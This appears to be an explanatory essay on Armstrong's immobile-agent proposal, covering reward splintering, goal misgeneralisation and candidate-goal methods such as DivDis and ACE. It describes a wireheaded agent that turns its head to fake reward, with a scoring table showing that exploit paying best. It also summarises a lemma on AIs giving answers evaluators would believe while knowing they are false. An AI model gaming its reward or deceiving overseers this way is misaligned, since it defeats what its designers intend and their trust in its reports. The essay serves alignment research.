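# Armstrong's "Immobile AI Makes a Move": extending a goal when an AI's world-model changes

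## The setup: an agent trained in one spot and then allowed to move

In *Immobile AI makes a move*, Stuart Armstrong (2021) proposed an experiment on what happens to an artificial agent's goal when the agent's picture of the world suddenly grows. An agent here is a program that perceives an environment and acts in it. Armstrong's agent learns a simple job while standing in one spot with one unchanging view, and is later allowed to walk around. The job was clear enough from the original spot, but nobody tells the agent what the job means from anywhere else. Armstrong, a senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he led the company Aligned AI, posted the idea on 17 September 2021 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

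The example features an agent in a simulated 3D world with a laser that can pick up and move nearby objects. At first the agent cannot walk, turn or tilt its view; it can only sweep the laser across the scene in front of it. Black cubes drop into that scene at irregular intervals, and the agent earns a reward for moving them to the bottom right of its field of view, where another agent picks them up. The two belong to a chain of agents that move black cubes across the map. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour through trial and error to collect more reward.

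Armstrong had in mind "something very similar to" XLand, an environment that the AI laboratory DeepMind had presented less than two months earlier, and he took his illustrations from DeepMind's paper. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes walled landscapes of floors and ramps, with simulated physics and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple and yellow. A player sees this world in the first person, as a colour image of 72 by 96 pixels, and holds objects with a beam, the counterpart of Armstrong's laser. It has separate controls for walking forwards and backwards, stepping sideways, turning the view left and right, tilting it up and down, grabbing, and using a gadget. Switching off the four controls for walking and looking would do most of what is needed to build the fixed agent, but an experimenter would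 also have to add a control for aiming the beam while the view stays still, which XLand lacks.

The rewards differ more deeply. A reward function is a rule that scores situations or actions, and so defines what a trained agent is supposed to achieve. In XLand, as Stooke and colleagues set it up, the rule takes the state of the simulated world and returns 1 at each time step in which the player's goal holds, and 0 otherwise. They build goals out of four relations (being near something, on something, seeing it, holding it), so a goal might be to have the black cube on the blue floor. Whether the cube is on the blue floor doesn't depend on where the player looks, whereas Armstrong's rule scores a place in the agent's own picture. None of the four relations can express that. Seeing comes closest, but it only checks whether an object appears in the player's view, not where. The later XLand 2.0,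 described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), added a relation for two objects touching and removed the ones about floors, so it can't express Armstrong's rule either.

For an agent that cannot turn its head, the difference between a position in its view and a place in the world hardly matters, because the bottom right of its view always shows the same patch of ground.

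### The release

Then the agent gains full mobility. It can explore and look anywhere, and it keeps learning, but it no longer receives any information about its reward.

Armstrong likens this continued learning to that of DeepMind's agents, which learn through play, but the comparison is limited. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation played roughly 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each game came with a description of its goal and matching rewards. The fixed agent has had one game, seen from one place, and Armstrong mentions no description of the goal. After its release, it can learn what lies behind its old post, how ramps work, and where the cubes come from and end up, but not whether any of this should count toward its goal. Armstrong doesn't say how the agent would learn without rewards; one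 way would be to train it to predict what it will see next.

The agent would keep acting even if its reward were cut off. Even in XLand, the part of the network that chooses actions never receives the reward, which Stooke and colleagues use only during training. A released agent can therefore keep competently pursuing whatever goal it has learned, but nobody corrects it any more.

In the meantime, the agent's world-model changes. This consists of the features it uses to describe the world, the situations these cover, and the probabilities it assigns to them. At its fixed post, the agent needs only a very simple world-model, in which a black patch appears in a flat picture, the laser drags it, and the patch reaches a corner. The agent may have learnt more than this, but the job doesn't require it. Once the agent moves around, that description becomes unworkable, because the patches change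 size and position with every step. It is much simpler to describe solid cubes at different places in a space that also contains the agent. A change like this in the basic features an agent uses to describe the world is called an ontology change.

Such changes come in degrees. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong described a continuum with ontology changes at one end and, at the other, the question of whether a car in a new colour is still a car. The car question has an obvious answer, but he said it can be really unclear what to do after an extreme ontology change. The cubes seem to fall somewhere in between. They are still black cubes, and the agent has no trouble recognising them, but "bottom right" no longer refers to a particular place in the world. Armstrong was worried about AI in general. He said that a system often becomes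 more capable because its world-model improves, and that things will go "hideously wrong" if its goals keep their old, naive definitions while that happens.

### Going back to the post, or turning the head

Armstrong lists two extensions of the old reward that he considers obvious. In the "ultra-conservative" one, the agent returns to its initial position, looks straight ahead, and stays there while it resumes moving black cubes with the laser. The agent forgoes any benefit of its new mobility, but it is back in the one situation where it knows what earns reward.

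In the other extension, the wireheaded one, the agent makes a black cube move downwards and rightwards in its field of vision, "maybe by turning its head". Wireheading roughly means manipulating a narrow measurement of a goal instead of pursuing the goal. Here the measurement is the cube's position in the agent's field of vision, which the agent can change by turning its head, without moving any cube.

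Where an object appears in a view depends on its direction from the viewer and on the direction the viewer faces. Suppose a cube lies at an angle *a* to the right of north and *b* above the horizon, while the head points *h* to the right of north and *p* above the horizon. For small angles, the cube appears about *a* − *h* to the right of the centre of the view and *b* − *p* above it. During training *h* and *p* never change, so the only way to send the cube towards the bottom right is to increase *a* and reduce *b*, which means moving the cube.

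After the release, the agent also controls *h* and *p*. If it turns its head left, *h* falls, *a* − *h* grows, and the cube slides to the right in its view. If it tilts its head up, *p* grows, *b* − *p* falls, and the cube sinks. For example, if the cube is straight ahead at eye level and the agent turns 20 degrees left and 10 degrees up, the cube appears 20 degrees right of centre and 10 degrees below it, even though it hasn't moved.

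The agent has other tricks besides turning its head. It can step left, which shifts a nearby cube to the right in its view, or climb a ramp, which makes the cube appear lower. It could also pick up one cube and keep sweeping it across its field of vision. In training, the available reward was limited by how often new cubes dropped, since the neighbour took the old ones away. The tricks may escape that limit, because the agent can turn its head back, which returns the cube to its earlier place in the picture, and start again. Repeating a trick would earn more reward only if the reward function counts each arrival in the corner separately, which Armstrong doesn't specify.

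Armstrong also doesn't specify which behaviour would be right. He refers to the "true" reward functions, in the plural and in quotation marks, but never defines them. The only hint of a purpose is the chain of agents, which suggests that somebody wants black cubes on the far side of the map. If so, turning the head achieves nothing, and going back to the post is useful as long as the neighbours keep working. But an agent with legs might do better to carry the cubes part of the way itself, and the example doesn't rule this out. The agent has never received a reward that depended on what happened to a cube after it reached the corner. It is hard to tell whether Armstrong left this gap on purpose, but it makes the example more realistic, since designers rarely manage to put everything they want into a training signal.

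The difficulty seems to go beyond a badly written reward that a designer could have fixed by rewarding cubes for crossing the map. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, commented under Armstrong's post that the ready-made reward function looked like a simplification and not a key part of the plan. He thought Armstrong would be just as interested in rewards that an agent learns from human feedback, such as people's choices between pairs of behaviours. That seems right, because people who judged the fixed agent's work would only have seen it working from its post, and their judgements would also leave open what it should do once it could move.

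### What Armstrong wanted to find out

Armstrong's experiment has four aims. The first is for the agent to generalise from its single point of view to the 3D world without anyone explicitly coding the transition. Machine-learning researchers would call this ontology change transfer learning, which means reusing in a new setting what a system learnt in an old one. The agent would have to work out for itself that the black patch in its old picture is the same thing as the solid cube it can now walk around.

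The next aim, and the key one in Armstrong's view, is to get the agent to generate candidate goals, which are different reward functions that all fit the rewards it received in training. He wants the list to include all the obvious conservative and wireheaded ones, and suggests a "diversity reward" for generating candidates that differ a lot from one another.

That use comes with the third aim, which is to see what the agent needs in order to select the "true" reward functions from the candidates. Armstrong suggests identifying what wireheading looks like, which is easier with examples, and then having the agent explicitly avoid it. The agent might also ask its programmers for more information, or settle on "conservative behaviour", by which he means behaviour that does well on as many of the candidate goals as possible. (Despite the name, this need not be the same as the ultra-conservative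 extension.) He writes that how much of this is feasible depends mainly on which candidates the agent generates.

The last aim is to analyse how the agent's features, many of them only implicit in its network, change between the fixed view and the 3D world. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the way features or concepts break down when moving from one world-model to another, and he has also tried to describe this mathematically. The clearest example here is the bottom right of the view.

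### A proposal without a published run

The post is a two-minute read that makes a proposal and reports no results. It is the first of six proposals that Armstrong (2021) collected in the sequence *AI Safety Subprojects*. The other five cover agents that learn to be conservative and then less so, how an AI learns betrayal, forcing neural networks to use models that researchers can then detect, extracting preferences from psychology papers, and finding several possible goals behind the same data in image classification and in the video game CoinRun.

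Armstrong had three criteria for a subproject. Its terms should be familiar to conventional machine-learning researchers, they should find it interesting to solve, and the solution should extend to the big issues in AI safety. The cubes meet the first two, since even a researcher with no interest in safety can see a transfer-learning problem in them. It is less certain that they meet the third. Armstrong also warned that he might re-edit the posts often, and he invited suggestions. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the idea seemed close to an existing method called inverse reward design, and cautioned that at least one project to scale up that method had proved hard to get working.

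A few web searches turned up no published run of the fixed-agent experiment, but they did not include a search for one on the preprint server arXiv. Armstrong told AXRP in 2022 that he and his colleagues had started their practical work with image classification because it was easier, and that they were still aiming to extend it to reinforcement learning. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later reported a reinforcement learning result in *CoinRun*, a simple platform game where the agent looked for a coin, again without any new information about its reward.

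## Why the old goal no longer settles what to do

Going back to the post and turning the head are very different actions, but both fit every reward the fixed agent ever received. In 2020, a year before he proposed the experiment, Armstrong developed a general mathematical framework for describing such situations. It covers world-models and what happens to a reward function when an agent replaces its world-model with a better one.

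Armstrong writes a world-model as *M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*}, where *F* is its set of features, *E* its set of environments and *Q* its probabilities. A feature might be the pressure of a gas or the colour of an object. The environments are the combinations of feature values for which the model holds. For Newtonian mechanics, these would be the speeds, masses and distances at which relativity and quantum effects make little difference. *Q* gives the probability of some facts given others. For instance, the ideal gas laws determine the temperature of a gas from its pressure, volume and amount.

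Armstrong wanted to compare one imperfect model with the next, not with an ideal reasoner that has considered every possible world from the start. Such a reasoner would move from classical to quantum physics by shifting probability between hypotheses, as it does after every observation, so nothing in its calculations would indicate that a goal might need attention at that point.

A new model *M*∗ = {*F*∗, *E*∗, *Q*∗} is a refinement of the old one if it covers everything the old one did and is better by some criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong links the two with a map *q*, which takes a new environment and returns the corresponding old one. The map only has to work on part of *E*∗, written *E*∗₀, but every old environment needs at least one new counterpart and may have many. If the new model also tracks how much room a gas's molecules take up, then what used to be "a litre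 of gas" may be a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, and *q* maps both to "a litre of gas". The new model must also do at least as well on the old questions, meaning that *Q*∗(*q*⁻¹(*E*₁) | *q*⁻¹(*E*₂)) has to be at least as good as *Q*(*E*₁ | *E*₂), where *q*⁻¹(*E*₁) stands for all the new environments that *q* takes to *E*₁.

Now suppose the agent had a reward function *R* on its old model. A refactoring is a reward function *R*∗ on the new model for which

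*R*∗(*e*∗) = *R*(*q*(*e*∗)) for every *e*∗ in *E*∗₀.

The new reward equals the old reward wherever a new environment corresponds to an old one. The equation does not constrain the new reward on the rest of *E*∗.

Armstrong illustrates this with an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which all the red objects are smooth cubes that stay dark at night and all the blue objects are furry eggs that glow. The old reward is one point for each red object. Once the model includes shape, texture and glow, counting cubes is a refactoring too, and so is any weighted mix of these counts whose weights add up to 1. In one of Armstrong's mixes, an object earns a point for being a cube and half a point each for being smooth and dark, but loses a point for being red. A red cube still earns 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1, so the mix fits all the training rewards even though it penalises redness. This does no harm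 while there are only red cubes and blue eggs. But if there is a single furry red cube among a billion red cubes and a trillion eggs, counting red objects and counting smooth objects give different totals.

### Ruling out strange exceptions

By that standard, however, every reward function would break down all the time. Suppose the new object is an ordinary red cube. A reward function that counts every red object except this one also fits all the earlier rewards, because the object wasn't there. The same problem arises if training merely continues for a few more seconds. Nelson Goodman illustrated it with "grue", an invented colour that applies to green things seen before a certain date and blue things seen after it.

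Armstrong therefore considers only "natural" refactorings, which must be both simple and consistent with the old rewards. If the old reward depended on an object's momentum, and momentum still makes sense in the new model, it is natural to keep rewarding momentum. Reward splintering happens when there is no single natural refactoring. Armstrong told AXRP that the old idea of temperature has two natural successors: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the way heat feels to us. A machine built to keep people "warm" would have to choose between them.

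Much depends here on what "natural" means, and Armstrong admitted that his definition was full of caveats and vague terms. What counts as simple depends on the vocabulary. For example, he noted that it makes a big difference whether a new feature is temperature or the deviation from a standard temperature.

Strange exceptions can also be correct. One commenter imagined a factory manager who keeps one red cube and one blue egg in a display case for visitors, which a sorting robot should leave alone. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a related case, in which somebody wants a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Armstrong answered that one should basically ignore such a reversal unless there are hints of it. That seems to deal with the display case too, but only if the robot has a feature for display cases and some evidence that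 they matter.

Armstrong told AXRP that he didn't know whether the framework was useful except as a thinking tool, and that it might be too general. He built it partly to reassure himself that any ontology change could be written in the same terms. For the fixed agent, it is useful mainly because it shows where somebody has to make a choice.

### The fixed agent before and after its release

At the post, the features *F* are the positions of black patches in the picture and the point where the laser is aimed. Because the reward is for moving something, the environments *E* are short sequences of possible events in that picture. *Q* contains predictions, for example that a patch follows the laser holding it and that a patch in the corner soon disappears. After the release, *F*∗ includes the positions in space of cubes, ramps, other agents and the agent itself, and the direction of its head.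 The obvious *q* takes any 3D situation in which the agent stands at its post looking straight ahead, and returns the picture it would see. That picture omits whatever is behind the agent, so countless 3D situations correspond to the same picture.

With this map, the refactoring equation applies only at the post. Once the agent walks away or turns its head, it is outside *E*∗₀, and both extensions that Armstrong calls obvious satisfy the equation.

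A different *q* would give a different answer. Suppose *q* returned the picture the agent currently sees, wherever it stands. If the agent turned its head and a cube slid into the corner of the picture, that situation would correspond to an old environment that earned a reward, and the equation would require the agent to count it. Only the wireheaded extension would satisfy the equation. One reason to reject this map is that, at the post, a patch slid across the picture only when something moved the cube, and that prediction fails once the agent turns its head. But a designer who matches new situations to old ones by comparing pictures may settle the agent's goal without meaning to.

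The order in which the agent learns also matters. An agent that sorts red cubes and blue eggs by colour alone, and then enters a wider world, has one natural way to extend its reward, which is to count red things. If it learns about shapes only later, it will keep counting red things. Had it compared its training directly with the full new model, it would have noticed that the reward might have been for cubes. Armstrong concluded that an agent should check for splintering against its original training environment, not its latest extension. The fixed agent could make the same mistake if it wandered around for a while before it had a 3D world-model. Under its old world-model, the only natural goal is to get black patches into the corner, and later refinements would preserve that goal. To avoid this, the agent would have to remember its training rewards and go back to them.

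### Four goals that fit the same training

The following illustration, which is not Armstrong's, makes the disagreement concrete. Ten cubes an hour drop in front of the post, the neighbours deliver every cube they get, and there are more black cubes elsewhere on the map. Four candidate goals each award one point at a time:

- VIEW: a black cube moves down and right into the corner of the agent's view.
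- POST: the same thing happens while the agent is at its original post, looking straight ahead.
- HANDOVER: a black cube reaches the pick-up point by laser, for the neighbour to collect.
- CHAIN: a black cube reaches the end of the chain.

During training, the four goals always give the same score. Even a mistake doesn't help to tell them apart, because a cube that the agent fails to move costs one point on each. Training the agent for another year at the post would add more data of the same kind. After the release, it has other options, with these hourly scores:

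| What the agent does | VIEW | POST | HANDOVER | CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the post and uses the laser | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Turns its head | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries cubes to the end of the chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The head-turner brings a cube into the corner once a minute, and VIEW counts each arrival separately. The carrier collects cubes from all over the map, holds them in the middle of its view, and bypasses its neighbours. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the best policy now depends on the goal. It is turning the head under VIEW, carrying under CHAIN, and staying under POST and HANDOVER. These last two still look identical in the table only because it leaves out a fourth policy, in which the agent moves closer to the pick-up point and uses its laser from there. HANDOVER would reward that policy, but POST would not.

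Armstrong suggested a way to measure this kind of disagreement in *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021). The agent compares the reward it could get by maximising each candidate separately with the reward it could get by maximising a weighted mix of them. Candidates get more weight if they are simple and fit the training data well. A gap above a threshold indicates that the reward has splintered. The best scores for the four goals above are 60, 10, 10 and 30. With equal weights, these average 27.5, while no single policy in the table averages more than 15. The gap is 12.5, compared with zero during training.

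*Reward splintering for AI design* also distinguishes feature splintering from reward splintering. Armstrong imagines an AI that is rewarded when people click a button to say they were happy with a conversation. If it notices that the people who click also smile, the rewarded feature has split into two, but the difference doesn't yet affect the reward. The reward splinters when the AI meets smiling people who leave without clicking, or bored people who click at random. The fixed agent could split its feature without moving, by working out that the corner of its picture and the pick-up point are different things, but its reward splinters only when it can act on the difference.

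Armstrong thought an agent might need extra caution when its own choices break a correlation. His example is an AI police officer for which the law was fixed during training, but which later becomes powerful enough to change it. Turning the head is a harmless example of an agent breaking a correlation. The corner could also stop matching the pick-up point because somebody moved the pick-up point, but when the agent turns its head, the agent itself causes the mismatch and may get credit for doing so.

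### Carrying over what the agent learned

The first aim of the experiment, getting from a single viewpoint to the 3D world, amounts to having the agent find *q* for itself. The definition of a refinement suggests putting the released agent back at its post and checking whether its new world-model predicts the old picture at least as well as the old one did. An experimenter could also check whether the agent can still aim the laser from elsewhere. An agent could pass both tests and remain undecided among all four goals, because knowing how cubes and lasers work in 3D doesn't determine what to do with them.

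Exploring helps the agent find out which goals it needs to distinguish, even without rewards. On AXRP, Armstrong gave an example from image classification, in which pictures of one zero above another are labelled "zero" and pictures of a one above another one are labelled "one". People see two features in these pictures, the top digit and the bottom digit, but there are hundreds, since any curve of either digit would be enough to sort them. If the system then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can vary independently, while the curves within each digit still occur together. The fixed agent's walks provide this kind of unlabelled data. One turn of the head separates VIEW from the other goals. HANDOVER and CHAIN are harder to separate if the neighbours never fail, and the agent may not do so until it sees or imagines a cube arriving by another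 route.

The fourth aim, to track how the agent's features change, is harder to pursue because a neural network doesn't come with a list of its features. In Armstrong's framework, a feature splinters if a reward for that feature would splinter, as "bottom right" clearly does. He also sketched a way to detect this in a network. Researchers guess what an internal feature stands for, check that the guess holds in training, and then look for situations where it fails. They might think, for example, that a network recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms, until a doctored picture shows otherwise. With the fixed agent, they could look for activity in the network that rises whenever a cube reaches the pick-up point, and then turn the agent's head. If the activity also rises when a cube merely slides into the corner of the view, the feature is now about the picture,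 and may have been all along. That would be useful to know, but the researchers still wouldn't know which goal the agent ought to have.

### What training cannot guarantee

Even if several goals fit the training rewards, training might not produce an agent with the wrong one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that it can, under certain assumptions. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe, but one of its lemmas applies to goals in general.

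The lemma concerns an intended goal *U* and a rival *Ũ*, and makes three assumptions. First, exactly the same policies are optimal for *U* and *Ũ* under all the conditions used in training. Second, every policy optimal for *Ũ* does very badly on *U* under some other condition. Third, the training procedure may output any agent that acts optimally in training. The procedure may then output an agent that competently pursues *Ũ* in new situations, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. The proof considers an agent that always does what is best for *Ũ*. In training, this is also best for *U*, so the procedure may output that agent, but the agent does very badly on *U* under the other condition.

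The cubes fit this pattern if CHAIN is the intended goal, VIEW is the rival, and the controls for walking and turning exist during training but do nothing. At the post, the same behaviour is best for both goals. After the release, the table's best policy for VIEW scores 0 on CHAIN, where the agent could have scored 30. If somebody had instead wanted cubes in the corner of the view, the carrier would be the one that misgeneralised.

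The result depends mostly on the assumption that training may produce any agent that is optimal in training. Actual training methods tend to favour some solutions over others, and the result would not apply to a method that reliably favoured the intended goal. Friedl and colleagues also show only that the wrong agent may emerge, not how likely this is, so the "impossibility" in their title means that the right agent cannot be guaranteed. When they apply the lemma to honesty, they consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but makes some outside it. Training may then produce an AI that gives the answers the evaluator would believe, even when the AI knows they are false.

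Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and explicitly set aside cases where the variables differ. So the fixed agent's problem doesn't require an ontology change. Even with a complete 3D world-model from its first day at the post, the agent would have no training data to separate VIEW from CHAIN. But the lemma also assumes that the intended goal has a definite meaning in the new situations. "Move it to the bottom right" may not have one, in which case it is unclear what the agent would be misgeneralising from.

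### New surroundings or new features

A commenter objected that Armstrong's framework conflated going out of distribution, which happens to a system, with splintering, which a learning system does to itself. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, so it goes by colour. If it then gets pictures of white cats and black dogs, it is out of distribution, meaning that its inputs differ from those it trained on, and it will make mistakes. But its features and probabilities are the same as before.

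Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since insights about one might apply to the other. The commenter replied that the two problems are prevented differently. Designers can keep a system from going out of distribution by improving its environment or helping it detect when the environment has changed, but they have to build the learning system differently to prevent dangerous changes in its features. The commenter agreed that once either problem has started, the remedies may be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong was more interested in what the agent itself could do at that point, ideally without being switched off. His framework covers both cases, because keeping the same features while extending the set of environments also counts as a refinement.

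The fixed agent is out of distribution as soon as it is released, before it has learned anything, and its features then change as it explores. The release makes the goals conflict, and the new features allow the agent to notice the conflict. If the agent stayed at its post and learned about the 3D world from videos, its features would change, but pursuing any of the four goals would still mean moving cubes with its laser. If it already had a 3D world-model when it was released, the goals would conflict immediately. If it were released but kept its old picture-based features, it would have only VIEW to pursue and would see nothing wrong with turning its head.

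The distinction therefore matters for prevention, as the commenter argued, but the commenter's own method can go wrong. The commenter proposed defining rewards only in terms of things that survive every change of world-model, namely the agent's physical sensor readings and motor commands. A reward based on the position of a black patch in the camera image meets that condition and would never splinter, yet the agent would earn 60 points an hour by turning its head. A designer could make turning the head useless by connecting the agent to a sensor at the pick-up point instead, but that would commit the agent to something like HANDOVER before anyone had decided whether it should be carrying the cubes.

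## Generating candidate goals from the same reward data

An agent can only select the right goal if that goal is among its candidates. Armstrong told AXRP that many people misunderstood his work as being about how an AI should choose between goals. He thought getting the right goal onto the list was a bigger challenge. He said "most of the battle is already won" if an AI is hesitating between making videos of happy people and making real people happy.

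According to Armstrong, most machine-learning methods produce one candidate goal from the reward data, and ensembles, in which several models train separately on the same data, produce a few more. Bayesian methods produce many, but he called this "a bit of a cheat" because they start with a probability for every goal they will ever consider. In a comment on the post, Gleave treated this as an advantage. He expected inverse reward design to do well with the fixed agent because it keeps an explicit distribution over possible reward functions. Someone would still have to make sure the distribution included goals like HANDOVER and CHAIN.

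### Why training settles on one goal

Training adjusts a network until it fits its data. Nothing then pushes it towards other explanations that also fit, and the one it reaches first is usually the simplest. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in their chest to treat it. A network can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the people it is meant for.

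Training a second network doesn't help much, because it tends to have the same bias as the first. Lee and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which water birds always appeared over water and land birds always appeared over land, then tested them on all four combinations of bird and background. Even the better of two separately trained networks, picked using extra labels, got only 36% right on its worst combination.

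The network's confidence is not a reliable warning either. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes a toy task in which one feature determines the label and another is only correlated with it. A network that relies on the second feature gives confident wrong answers when the two features no longer occur together. An immobile agent that asked for help only when its confidence was low might therefore never ask about turning its head.

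An agent can't use confidence to pick the best of several explanations either. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted an image classifier to blurred pictures five times, each time training it without labels to give more confident answers. The five versions ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The researchers' solution is to keep several versions, train them to differ from one another and average their answers. This improves the classifier, but averaging hides the disagreement that an agent would need to notice.

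### Agreeing on old data and disagreeing on new data

Armstrong suggested a "diversity reward" but gave no formula for it. He planned to try the idea first in CoinRun, in a proposal he presented as a simpler version of the fixed-agent project. In CoinRun's usual levels the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" explain the reward equally well. Armstrong wanted an algorithm that would produce both goals. The candidates were supposed to be independent, but he still had to work out a general definition of independence.

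Lee and colleagues used a statistical definition in their algorithm, DivDis. Suppose the labelled pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would be right every time. DivDis therefore trains one network with two or more "heads", which share most of the network but give separate answers. It also uses unlabelled pictures, some of which might show cows in the desert. Training minimises

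Σᵢ fit(*fᵢ*) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*fᵢ*, *fⱼ*) + λ₂ Σᵢ reg(*fᵢ*).

The first term counts the mistakes of each head *fᵢ* on the labelled pictures. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which is zero if one head's answer gives no information about the other's. The third penalizes a head for giving the same answer to every picture. λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

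Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as often as possible could produce two heads that rely on the same feature, with one answering "camel" whenever the other answers "cow". Requiring independence rules this out, because anyone who knew one head's answer could work out the other's.

DivDis then requests labels for the pictures on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. In the bird task, the selected head scored 82.4% on its worst combination. Another task placed handwritten zeros next to photographs of cars, and ones next to photographs of trucks. When the digit no longer predicted the vehicle, older methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis got over 75% right. A single label was enough to find the better head.

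### Smiling faces and written words

Aligned AI published a harder test in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022). Its labelled HappyFaces pictures show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them, and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of face and word. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for faces and one for words, without being told which combination each unlabelled picture shows. Which classifier is right depends on the system's purpose, since going by the word would be a mistake in a system meant to recognise emotions but not in one meant to read text.

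The mix rate is the percentage of unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word conflict. The lower it is, the fewer clues the algorithm has. Scores are averages over the four combinations, and an algorithm that learned only the words and used them for both jobs would average 0.75. Aligned AI's own method, then unpublished, reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%. DivDis works best at around 50%, because its formula penalises classifiers that are not independent. At a mix rate of 10%, the correct classifiers agree on nine pictures out of ten, so they are far from independent.

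One commenter objected that the benchmark seemed to test clustering (sorting unlabelled data into groups). An algorithm could sort the pictures into four groups and use the labels to recognise the two familiar ones. It could then build one classifier that counts the third group as happy and the fourth as sad, and another that does the reverse. The commenter didn't expect this to win any contest, because the sorting step doesn't use the information in the labels.

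The team replied after a later remark that a real product should use engineers' knowledge of its field. The team agreed, and explained that HappyFaces was a toy model for detecting and correcting unexpected splintering in a system already in use. The method would help the engineers who had trained that system and were monitoring it.

This clarifies the purpose of the benchmark but doesn't really answer the point about clustering. The objection seems fair, though not very damaging. If the fixed agent could sort its experiences after the release into "cube moved" and "only my head moved", it would have done much of the work of generating candidates. The weakness of HappyFaces is instead that its designers chose the groups in advance.

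### Moving the coin

Armstrong and colleagues returned to CoinRun in 2023 with ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). To their knowledge, nobody had yet applied this kind of method to reinforcement learning. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent kept going right, and in one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

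The ACE agent also received rewards only in levels where the coin was on the right. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards. It mostly headed right, and it stored images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right end and getting the coin.

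A person could then provide a single bit of information by looking at two pictures, each showing a situation that scored highly on a different candidate, and picking the correct one. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. A "prudent" version maximised the average of both candidates without using a human answer.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
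|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always goes right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE agent averaging both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE agent told which candidate is right | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent. This compares the two agents' gains over the baseline, 16.20 and 3.63, which differ by a factor of about 4.5. Subtracting the baseline is reasonable because an agent that runs right picks up many coins by accident. But the best agent collected only about a fifth more coins than the standard one, and still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

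Some of the gain might also come from the extra practice in the new levels. Giving the standard agent the same amount of practice at going right would have been useful. But that practice wouldn't explain why the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, in the same level where the standard agent got stuck at the wall.

### How ACE looks for disagreement

The CoinRun paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't explain how ACE finds its candidate goals. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, described a version that sorts images and texts into two classes, 0 and 1. This version also has two heads that must both fit the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, ACE makes the heads disagree only where they already disagree most.

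Suppose the first head gives a picture a 30% chance of belonging to class 1, and the second gives it 60%. The probability that the first head answers 0 and the second answers 1 is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. ACE ranks all the pictures in a batch by this probability and takes the top *k*. It makes a second list for the opposite disagreement, in which the first head answers 1 and the second 0. The loss on the unlabelled data is then

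mean over list (0,1) of [ℓ₁(0) + ℓ₂(1)] + mean over list (1,0) of [ℓ₁(1) + ℓ₂(0)],

where ℓ₁(0) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the first head gives to class 0, and so on. If the picture above makes the first list, its loss is −ln 0.42, or about 0.87. Training reduces this by making the two heads more confident in their opposite answers. Pictures on neither list don't count at all, so the heads can go on agreeing about them.

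The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, which determines *k*. With a bound of 10% split equally between the two lists, a batch of 64 pictures puts three on each. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible loss as long as the bounds don't exceed the true rates. DivDis has this property only when the two features are independent, and D-BAT, a rival method that rewards disagreement everywhere, has it only when they always conflict. The property doesn't guarantee success, since ordinary training has it too and still finds only one explanation.

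They tested the methods on six datasets, including the birds, the digits with vehicles, photographs of celebrities and pairs of sentences, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above, and poorly at lower rates. In the ordinary version of the bird task, where some training pictures break the pattern, ACE with the higher bound identified the bird in 92.8% of pictures and the background in 90.7%. DivDis scored 91.0% and 72.9%. The background score matters because an agent needs good versions of all its candidate goals before it knows which one is right.

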